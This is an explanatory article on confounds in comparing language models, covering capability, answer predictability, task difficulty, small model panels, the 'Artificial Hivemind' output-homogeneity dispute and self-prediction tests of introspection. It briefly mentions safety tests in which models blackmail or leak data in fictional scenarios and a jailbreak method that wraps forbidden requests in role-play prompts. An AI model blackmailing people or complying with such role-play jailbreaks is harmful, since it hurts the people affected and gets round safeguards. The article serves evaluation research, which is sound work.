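# Confounds in cross-model evaluation: when model capability, target predictability and task difficulty vary together

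## What a comparison between models assumes

A cross-model comparison is a claim, based on evaluation scores, that two or more language models differ in some property. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. An evaluation gives each model a set of questions or tasks and turns the answers into a number. If the set and the scoring rule are fixed, researchers usually call the evaluation a benchmark. They compare models to find out, for instance, whether larger models describe their own behaviour more accurately than smaller ones, or whether one developer's models show less social bias than another's.

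Using two models' scores to compare them on a property assumes that the models differ in that property and in nothing else that affects the score. This is rarely true, because two models on a leaderboard typically differ in size, age, training data and developer, and any of these can change the score for reasons unrelated to the property.

Epidemiologists call a factor a confounder if it varies with the exposure they are studying and also affects the outcome. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives an example. People with more exposure to substance X also smoke more, and smoking causes the disease, so X can look harmful even if it is harmless. Unless the researchers allow for smoking, their estimate is off by an unknown amount in an unknown direction. In comparisons between models, the exposure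 is size or developer, and the usual confounders are capability, target predictability and task difficulty.

### What goes into a score

A model's capability, or how well it performs tasks in general, also affects its scores on tests of other things. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may an unbiased one that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and checked which benchmarks rank the models alike. The ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23; a correlation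 runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no relation). A better BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning, though these correlations cannot establish why any one model picked John.

More capable models do not always score higher. *Safetywashing* (2024) proposed a general check, which correlates a safety score with a combined capability score across models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on about twenty models. Its capability measure, built from two knowledge tests, correlated +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 40 models, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16.

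Target predictability is how easily someone can guess a target model's answers without any special knowledge of that model. The target is the model whose behaviour someone, often the model itself, predicts, judges or describes. Suppose one model, asked a hundred times for a colour, answers "blue" 90 times and "green" 10 times, while another spreads its answers evenly over five colours. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 90% of the time for the first model and 20% for the second. If both models had to predict their own answers, the first could score 90% with no self-knowledge. Real behaviour is guessable too. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) predicted each model's behaviour from the average behaviour of other models, without asking the model itself, and reached a mean correlation of 0.53 over nine evaluations.

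The usual measure of this spread is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answer i. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero; the blue model has about 0.47 bits and the five-colour model 2.32. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model settles on a few answers to a question that allows many. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it as training that concentrates a model on a few high-reward responses and suppresses others that are just as valid. To predict a low-entropy model's answers, a guesser still has to know which answer it favours, in this case blue.

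Task difficulty depends on which model is answering. A large model may almost always get a two-digit multiplication right, while a small one gets it right only about half the time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate questions and models on the same scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. They also point out that a test can get harder without demanding more skill, for example by putting ten simple additions into one item and giving credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that adds correctly 99% of the time would pass about 90% of these items and one that adds correctly 95% of the time would pass about 60%, so a four-point difference in accuracy on single additions becomes a difference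 of about thirty points in the test score.

### One gap, three unknowns

Take an invented case. On a test of self-prediction a small model scores 60% and a large one 72%. The 12-point gap might be 12 points of self-knowledge. It might equally be 2 points of self-knowledge, 6 from the large model's more predictable answers and 4 because the questions were easier for it. (Capability has no column of its own here because it enters through how hard the questions are for each model.)

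| Property | Predictability | Difficulty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| −3 | 9 | 6 | 12 |

All three rows fit the data perfectly because one equation cannot determine three unknowns. In the last row, the large model has less self-knowledge than the small one. Two equal scores can also hide a real difference if the other factors cancel it out. Even this assumes that the factors simply add. If a model's predictability matters more on easy questions than on hard ones, there are more than three unknowns.

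### Why the factors move together

These factors tend to rise together, though the evidence is stronger for some links than for others. If they varied independently, a comparison over enough models would average them out.

The tendency for larger models to be more capable is well established, but it has exceptions. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size accounts for about 81% of the variance in factual recall scores, but only about half of the variance in linguistic competence. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that the three smallest BLOOM models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were better at telling impossible events from improbable ones than the models with 3 and 7 billion. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) compared three models on African languages, and the largest came second, by a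 margin too small to distinguish from chance.

In a fixed set of questions, more are easy for a more capable model, almost by definition.

Larger models are often also newer and have had more post-training, which is the further training that turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant. There are many exceptions, such as the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters within one generation.

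Post-training makes answers more uniform. The evidence for this is good because *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) held size constant, following one 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, through its successive stages of training. Over 15 tasks, the two finished assistant versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. How much variety was lost at each stage depended on the data. Fine-tuning on example answers left one version with 62% less variety than the base model, and the other, whose examples came from more sources, with 38% less. Versions that skipped the example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, kept 93%. "Post-trained" therefore covers a range of conditions, and two developers' models of equal size can differ considerably in how predictable their answers are.

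It is less clear whether size itself makes assistants more uniform. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories. Variety grew with size among the base models but fell among the post-trained versions, except that it stayed roughly flat when the post-trained Llama models wrote several stories in one go. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow post-training data more closely. That is plausible, but results from two model families on one task are not enough to establish a general rule.

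Task difficulty and predictability also vary together. Karouzos and colleagues found that in one version of Olmo, the variety of its answers fell to 36% of the base level on school mathematics problems, which the model solved 92% of the time, but only to 54% on geometry problems, which it solved half the time. An easy test can therefore both raise a model's score and make its answers easier to predict.

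Researchers still disagree about whether more capable models also resemble each other more, which would make each of them easier to predict from the rest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, more often give the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that similarity rises with capability, beyond what accuracy explains, and concludes that question difficulty is not a significant confounder. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) disputes that conclusion about difficulty, finding that much of the apparent similarity among 72 models disappears once the statistical model allows some questions to be harder than others. The disagreement is largely over how much agreement to expect from unrelated models.

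The direct solution is to train models that differ in only one respect. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports training five Chinese models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with the same architecture and the same 30 billion tokens of training text. The stated reason was that earlier work outside English had relied on released models and so could not separate the effect of size from that of other differences. Very few groups can afford to do this with frontier models, so most comparisons use whatever developers have released.

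### Baselines, floors and ceilings

A score should be compared with a baseline, the score a model could reach without the property being tested. For multiple-choice tests, the simplest baseline is guessing. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for guessing with (Acc − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where Acc is accuracy and K is the number of options, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 60% then becomes 0.20 on a two-option test and 0.47 on a four-option test.

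Besides guessing, a model can score points by always giving the same answer. Wang and colleagues looked at R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of the records it labels unsafe that really are unsafe. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so that model would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower even though all five could to some degree tell safe records from unsafe ones, so a higher F1 score does not necessarily mean better judgement.

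Floor and ceiling effects hide differences between models at the ends of a scale. Wang and colleagues also tried to get models to answer forbidden requests by wrapping each request in a role-play prompt. Eleven of 22 models refused every request, so half the panel tied at a perfect score. Averaging over three kinds of prompt broke the tie, and the correlation with another test of harmful compliance rose from 0.50 to 0.72. Floors have a similar effect. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the relation between model size and self-assessed competence weakens on tasks near the limit for every model. A ceiling can also create an apparent difference between models. An aid that would otherwise add ten points to any model's score adds ten to a score of 60 but at most two to a score of 98, so the stronger model appears to benefit little from it.

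### Noise shrinks, a confounder stays

Random noise is the variation in results that comes from which questions happened to be sampled. Asking more questions reduces it. In the invented example above, 100 questions per model give a gap of 12 points with a margin of about 13 either way, so chance could explain the gap. With 10,000 questions per model, the margin falls to 1.3 points and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Even then, self-knowledge may account for only 2 of the 12 points, and something else for the other 10.

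Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, show the same thing in a simulation. The treatment had no effect on the simulated patients, so the true relative risk was 1, but a hidden factor made both the treatment and the illness slightly more likely. As the number of patients grew, the confidence interval narrowed around a value above 1, which works out to about 1.17 from their formulas. A small study would probably have reported, correctly, that it found no effect, but a large one would have confidently reported an increased risk that the treatment did not cause.

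### A dozen models are a dozen data points

Adding more questions also doesn't make up for having too few models. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, imagine a researcher who thinks that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. He can weigh one male and one female brain five times each, or weigh five male and five female brains once each. Both plans yield ten numbers, but the first can't show whether sex affects brain weight, because the two mice may differ for any number of reasons. Counting repeated measurements as independent cases is what biologists call pseudoreplication, and Lazic and colleagues found it in 46% of the published animal experiments they sampled.

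For a claim about scale, the sample is the set of models. If m models answer k questions each, the variance of their average score is roughly A/m + B/(mk), where A reflects how much models differ from one another and B how much a single model's answers scatter. Raising k shrinks the B term toward zero but leaves A/m unchanged. For a claim about two named models on one kind of question, the questions are the sample, so adding more of them does help. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) scored 28 models on about 330 forecasting questions, some 9,240 pairs of model and question, and still treats its sample size for comparisons between models as 28. The paper notes that resampling the panel of models by computer tests how stable a result is but adds no models.

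A rank correlation across a dozen models is imprecise. With 12 models, its standard error is about 0.30 if no true relation exists, so correlations of up to about 0.6 in either direction are compatible with chance. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.27 for its 15 models, which is small enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had only six models, and the interval for its correlation ran from −0.85 to +0.70. It would have needed about 29 models to detect a true correlation of 0.5 reliably. Standard significance tests are also too lenient when there are few models. According to *GYROval* (2026), with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually has a rate of 8% to 12%.

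Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records and declining harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Even the number of models overstates the evidence, because many models are related. *PhyloLM* (2024) estimated how closely models are related from the text they produce, and used those estimates alone to predict about 48% of the variance in their benchmark scores. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) therefore counts independent families when calculating how much data a study needs, and warns that extra measurements cannot replace independent families. The twelve entries in Blandfort and Pawar's study come from nine base models, three of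 which appear twice, with and without reasoning.

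## Variety in open-ended answers: the "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

The studies of shared errors used questions that have a right answer. A request for a metaphor or a story has many good answers, so models have more room to differ, and it is harder to say how much they should differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that models differ remarkably little. A model given the same request many times tends to repeat itself, and different models tend to give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that people who rely on such models could come to write and think more alike.

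Jiang and colleagues took their requests from Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 open-ended questions that they selected from real conversations with chatbots. In the best-known example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. The researchers plotted the 1,250 responses and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For 79% of the sets of responses that one model gave to one request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Responses to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar responses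 to each request came from about eight different models on average. If each model wrote in its own way, all 50 could come from a single model.

Jiang and colleagues then tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing each next word that is meant to increase variety. Even so, 61% of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that a remedy would require changes to training.

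### One cluster or two

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They fixed twelve topics in advance and collected 50 responses per model on each topic, 9,000 in all. They also reanalysed responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

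The two clusters come from a plot that shows only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. These directions captured 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data and 18% to 19% in the original time metaphors, so responses that are close together in the plot may be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out. Clustering methods that use many more dimensions mostly found more than two groups, but their counts varied so widely that they are weak evidence for any particular number. On the original time metaphors, one method found 42 groups, a second found five and a third found four. With coarser settings, the second and third methods each found exactly two.

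Schaeffer and colleagues got a clearer answer by having Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, record what each response compares time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new time metaphors and 90.2% of the 2,150 original ones. Weaving appeared in 13.6% of the new metaphors and 3.3% of the originals. A second instance of the model labelled 200 of the responses without access to the first labels, and its labels matched on whether a river was present in 198 of them.

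So the second cluster hardly exists in the original responses. A pool with one dominant answer is more concentrated than one split between two, so this does not make the models more varied than Jiang and colleagues thought. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the responses are concentrated, but argue that the shape of the distribution matters for the remedy, because the rarer metaphors already appear under the ordinary prompt and a better prompt might bring out more of them.

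The choice of time as an example also favours the original argument. The average similarity between one model's responses was 0.854 for time, the highest of the twelve topics, and 0.741 for food, the lowest. When Claude Fable 5 sorted responses by their main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the responses about time and 23% of those about nature.

The new experiment also has a confounder. Its models are mostly newer, and its prompt asked for a metaphor "about" time where the original asked for one "involving" time, so either difference could explain a different result. The reanalysis of the original responses is therefore stronger evidence than the new data, although the reanalysis is not an exact repetition either, since the 43 shared models are not the 25 behind the famous plot. Newer models show little sign of being more varied. The average similarity between responses from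 the same model, across all twelve topics, was 0.805, in line with the original figure.

### How similar should two answers be?

Responses to the same request, whether from people or models, will be more alike than responses to different requests if they stay on topic. Responses to different requests may have no subject in common, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere. This is partly why a similarity of 0.8 seems very high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for responses to different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the same baseline and got a median of 0.11, with only about one pair in 2,000 above 0.8.

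They therefore propose a stricter baseline, the same-prompt null (a null is the result expected if the effect under study is absent). This baseline consists of pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief who steals hours. For 15 requests, they found these pairs by having Claude Fable 5 assign each response to one core idea. For 50 requests, they used a clustering program to group the embeddings and took pairs from different groups. The second method is partly circular because it uses the embeddings both to define the groups and to measure similarity, but the two methods agree fairly well.

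| Pairs of responses to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, labelled by a model (15 requests) | 54% | 20% |
| Different groups, found by clustering (50 requests) | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs in Jiang and colleagues' min-p test | 81% | 61% |

The original pairs exceed the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The stricter comparison therefore leaves 29 to 41 percentage points of the original 61%. This effect is substantial, but much smaller than the original baseline implied.

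The stricter baseline may be somewhat too strict. All its responses come from language models, so if the models share a writing style, that style raises the baseline and hides part of the homogeneity that Jiang and colleagues wanted to measure. Only responses from people could settle this, and they would also show whether people are more original than the models. People may not be, since "time is a river" is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample from crowd workers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

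Using a single threshold for all requests is also a problem, because the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one request to 0.90 for another. Two models that answered different requests could therefore get very different similarity scores even if their ideas were equally varied. Even within one request, similarity only modestly predicts whether two responses share an idea. A pair that shares an idea has a higher similarity than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

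The finding that the 50 most similar responses come from about eight models also lacks a proper baseline. If it made no difference which model wrote a response, 50 responses drawn at random from the 1,250 would include about 22 of the 25 models, because each model has roughly a one in eight chance of being left out. Complete separation between models would give one, so eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing. Nobody has worked out what the figure would be for 25 writers with different habits.

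Splitting the total variety into two parts also shows how alike the models are. Schaeffer and colleagues measure variety as the average of one minus the cosine similarity over pairs of responses. If each model contributes the same number of responses, the total is exactly the sum of the average variety within a model and the variety between models. For the metaphors about time, the total was 0.301 and the variety within models was 0.144, which leaves 0.157 between them. Over the twelve topics, variety between models averages about 44% of the total. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models are interchangeable, although some of the difference may be in layout and length.

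Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish that the hivemind exists. They do not claim to have disproved it. Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on 6 October 2026. In the new version, they call the weaver cluster "secondary", state their claims about the baseline and about training more cautiously, and concede that embeddings may miss some of the variation in creative writing. They do not cite the reanalysis.

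### Counting answers when some models write menus

Counting distinct answers gives the same weight to an answer that appears once and one that appears a thousand times. The effective number of answers accounts for how common each one is. It equals exp(H), where H is the entropy calculated with natural logarithms, or 2^H if H is in bits. Three equally common answers give 3. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give an entropy of 0.64 with natural logarithms and an effective number of about 1.9, because the two rare answers add little. Two answers with 50% each give 2.0, which is almost the same although the distribution is quite different, so it helps to report the share of the most common answer as well.

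For the 750 new time metaphors, the effective number is 6.23, which is surprisingly high given that four out of five responses mention a river. It is high because 132 responses offered the user several metaphors to choose from, and each metaphor was counted separately. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number is 1.86.

Five of the 15 models wrote menus, and three Gemini models wrote 125 of the 132 menus. The five OpenAI models wrote none. Comparing the two developers by this count would make Google's models look far more varied, but much of the gap comes from whether a model offers one answer or several.

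Leaving out the menus removes 125 of the 150 responses from those three Gemini models and so changes which models the result describes. An alternative is to keep every response but count only its first metaphor. Calculated from the counts that Schaeffer and colleagues publish, the river's share is then 76% and the effective number is about 2.5, so most of the fall from 6.23 is due to the format. The rest reflects a difference in what the menus put first, since only 45 of the 132 opened with a river. These Gemini models may really be more inventive, or a model that is about to write a list may have less reason to start with the obvious choice.

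In the original data, one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had a similar effect. It answered with long brainstorming lists, and its 50 responses supplied 37% of all the comparisons recorded for the 43 models. Without this model, the effective number drops from 7.11 to 2.05.

The most direct way to control for format is to limit answers to one word. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," eight times each, and compared the answers by exact match. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word. In an earlier trial that used free-form answers and embeddings, ernie-4.5 had seemed the clearest outlier in content, but the difference came from its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, it was in the more conventional half of the models.

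Parikh checked whether limiting answers to one word had caused the agreement. Without the limit, oak was still the most common answer, at 95%. The ranking of the models changed more, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two versions, so a model's rank depends partly on the form of the answer. Some of the most common answers also changed. The most common painter was Picasso with the one-word limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

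The census also compares models with people, on much simpler requests than a metaphor. The human answers come from published studies from around 2004, in which American students listed examples of everyday categories. Parikh used the first example each student gave. Over 14 categories, with one vote per model and per person, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The models and students had different tasks, and the students were a narrow group, though a broader one would probably have varied more. The comparison supports Jiang and colleagues' general claim better than their own baseline does, but it covers only the choice of a single word.

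### Variety among acceptable answers

A model can also score high on variety because many of its answers are bad. Suppose two models each name a tree 100 times. The first says oak 80 times, pine 10 times and maple 10 times, for an effective number of 1.9. The second says oak 60 times and gives 40 different answers that are not trees, for an effective number of 8.6. If only real trees count, the second model's effective number falls to 1.0, below the first model's.

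Something similar happens in the census. Phi-4 agreed least with the other models, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand. Fifteen were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral, and most of the rest did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. Phi-4 is unusual partly because it gives valid but uncommon examples and partly because it makes mistakes, and its score does not separate the two.

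Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found the same problem in a collection of 1.1 million poems by 16 models. They counted the words that only one family of models used. Some are ordinary words, like "remarkably", which only Google's Gemma models used. Others are errors. OLMo wrote "unwavsystem" where it apparently meant "unwav'ring", and GPT-OSS split "fleeting" with a dash, which left "eting" as a new word. Much of the vocabulary unique to the Ministral models is French, although the poems were supposed to be in English. Every one of these words raises a model's raw count of distinct words.

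Any comparison of variety therefore has to hold quality fixed, for instance by discarding unacceptable answers and then comparing equal numbers of the remaining ones, since a larger sample turns up more rare answers. Deciding what is acceptable is difficult. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared them with scores from automatic judges. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when the responses were of similar quality, and when the raters disagreed. An automatic filter may still be good enough to remove nonsense, but it could also throw out unusual answers that people would have liked. In their comparison of variety, Jiang and colleagues chose sampling settings that produced coherent text and did not study quality.

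Quality also matters for the argument about remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of min-p sampling is weak evidence about other methods, particularly since a reanalysis of the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors shows no gain in variety. They tried five rewordings of the prompt. One of the most effective, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled embeddings (roughly the number of directions in which they vary) from 43.7 to 120.2.

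The ideas changed less than the embeddings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, and under the strongest rewordings the share of responses that did not fit any identifiable idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those responses could be original or confused. The experiment shows that rewording a prompt can change results on the measures Jiang and colleagues relied on, which weakens their case for changing the training. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the reworded prompts give better poetry.

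### Size and release date

Models that give few different answers are also easier to predict, so it matters whether variety falls as models get larger or newer. Neither the census nor the poetry study finds a simple trend.

Parikh scores each model by surprisal. An answer scores −log₂ of its share among the other models' answers, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other answers match it, and 3 bits if one in eight does. The average scores run from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Phi-4.

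Small models do not cause the agreement, although they know fewer trees and painters and so might be expected to fall back on obvious answers. Among the 87 models from major American and Chinese laboratories and enterprise developers, the most common answer made up 64% of answers on average. Among the other 18, mostly small or tuned to have a particular personality, it made up 56%. Removing 17 smaller models from the first group left its figure almost unchanged, at 65%. This is not evidence that larger size causes the agreement, because the two groups also differ in developer and post-training, and Parikh says that the panel cannot separate these factors.

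Newer models appear more conventional, though part of this trend may reflect differences in model size. Within the product lines of six developers, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, which would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But these product lines mix large and small models. The Gemini line, for example, runs from 2.5 Pro to 3.6 Flash, a smaller and faster model. When Parikh compared flagships with flagships and small models with small models, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily arise by chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models still became more conventional over time, while several of the latest Claude models became less so. Without Claude, the correlation is −0.40, but Parikh decided to leave Claude out after seeing the results, so that figure is only suggestive.

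Some of the differences between models come from how companies run them. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero it should always pick the likeliest one. When Parikh asked for a temperature of zero, WizardLM-2 went from 3.04 bits, the fifth most unusual score, to 0.94, the most conventional of all. Only 58 of the 105 services applied the setting. The rest included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, so for many of the most conventional models we can't separate the effect of training from that of the provider's settings. Reasoning before answering also affects the score. The 25 models that let users turn it off averaged 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

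The best-controlled comparison in the census is between two DeepSeek models with the same base model. Version v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23. Neither size nor the original pretraining can explain this gap, so it must come from later training. At temperature zero, the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so about two thirds of it came from how widely the newer model spread its answers and one third from which answer was most likely.

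Matthews and Hamilton controlled the requests more tightly. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models write a request for each combination, so that no single wording could favour one model. All 16 poem-writing models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, answered the same requests. To measure overlap in vocabulary, they used only requests that every model had answered properly. But they left each model at its own default sampling settings, and differences in those settings may affect variety.

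On this measure, the two smallest Qwen3 models were the most repetitive, with an average overlap of 0.148 between poems of the same form and subject. The opposite would be expected if larger models were generally less varied. Two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had almost the same overlap, 0.097 and 0.096. The developer and its training methods may matter more here than size. Model families also differ in what they repeat. The Gemma models used the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

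Larger models used more distinct rhyming words, with a correlation of 0.77 between parameter count and the number of such words. When rhyming words were measured as a share of each model's total vocabulary, the correlation was 0.47 and not statistically significant. Matthews and Hamilton take this to mean that size increases the number of rhyming words a model has without making it better at using them. That is hard to establish with 16 models, because the 95% intervals are roughly 0.43 to 0.91 for the first correlation and −0.03 to 0.78 for the second, so the two could easily be equal. The count of rhyming words also isn't adjusted for the length of the poems, and a model that writes more lines has more chances to rhyme.

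## Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model with predictable answers can predict itself well without any self-knowledge, so correct self-predictions are weak evidence of self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, which trains a second model on the first model's behaviour and checks whether the first still predicts itself better.

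Binder and colleagues studied whether language models can introspect. Under their definition, model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably doesn't count, because it is likely to be in the training data or the prompt. Binder and colleagues could not give M2 all of M1's training data, so they gave it examples of M1's behaviour and assumed that these would work about as well.

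### Two models learn one model's behaviour

The researchers recorded M1's answers to short prompts, such as an unfinished sentence, a list of animals to continue or a multiple-choice question. They then asked about a property of each answer. For example, if M1 would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer to a question about the second character of its response is "u". They didn't ask for the whole response because M1 could have ignored the hypothetical and simply continued the sentence. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

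M1 learned from about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and M2 learned from the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour. Training slightly changed M1's behaviour, so M2's examples came from M1 after training, which should have given M2 a small advantage. The models trained on six datasets and were tested on six others, but the properties they had to predict stayed the same. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of Wikipedia completions and then be tested on predicting the second character for animals.

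The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta. For the two models that Binder and colleagues compared most fully, the accuracies on the test datasets were:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was generally more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama's behaviour 17 points less accurately than Llama did. More training data did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

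The baseline was the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, but some of that rise may have nothing to do with self-knowledge, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions or answered them in the wrong form, and those responses counted as errors. Trained models nearly always complied, so refusals don't explain the gap between M1 and M2.

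Binder and colleagues also tested whether M1 could predict how often it would give each answer. A model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On the animal lists, the average error was 23.0 points for untrained Llama, 21.3 after cross-training (training on another model's behaviour) and 8.7 after self-training. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so the information about the other answers must have come from somewhere else. Llama's advantage was clear for first words and second characters, but not for the ethical and multiple-choice questions.

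### Changing what the model does

If M1 had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should still match its old behaviour after that behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues took the self-trained GPT-4o and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The examples included no prediction tasks. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

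The extra training could have made the new behaviour easier to guess by causing mode collapse. To check this, Binder and colleagues resampled the test prompts so that the most common answer was equally common before and after the change. GPT-4o still predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. But the experiment had no second model that learned from the same 1,000 answers, so it cannot show how much of the change another model could have predicted. Binder and colleagues call the result indirect evidence.

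A later experiment suggests that such updating depends on how many of the training explanations fit the model's current behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) varied this share while training Qwen3-8B to explain its answers to questions that contained hints. When at least 70% of the training explanations fitted, the model's own explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, they matched neither well.

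Binder and colleagues also found that models could not beat the baseline when predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. One possible reason is that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then identifying the property in question, which it may be able to do for one word but not for a whole review.

Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, which was trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Self-prediction training did not consistently improve performance on a broader test of what models know about themselves and their situation. The only clear gain was on a task that closely resembled the training.

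### When 60% is better than 88%

Even with a baseline, it is easy to misread accuracies for different targets. Suppose one predictor is right 88% of the time about a target whose most common answer covers 85% of cases, and another is right 60% of the time about a target whose most common answer covers 45%. Like the correction for guessing, a skill score measures how much of the room above the baseline a predictor uses:

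skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The first predictor has a skill of (0.88 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.20. The second has a skill of (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.27, so it has learned more about its target despite its lower accuracy.

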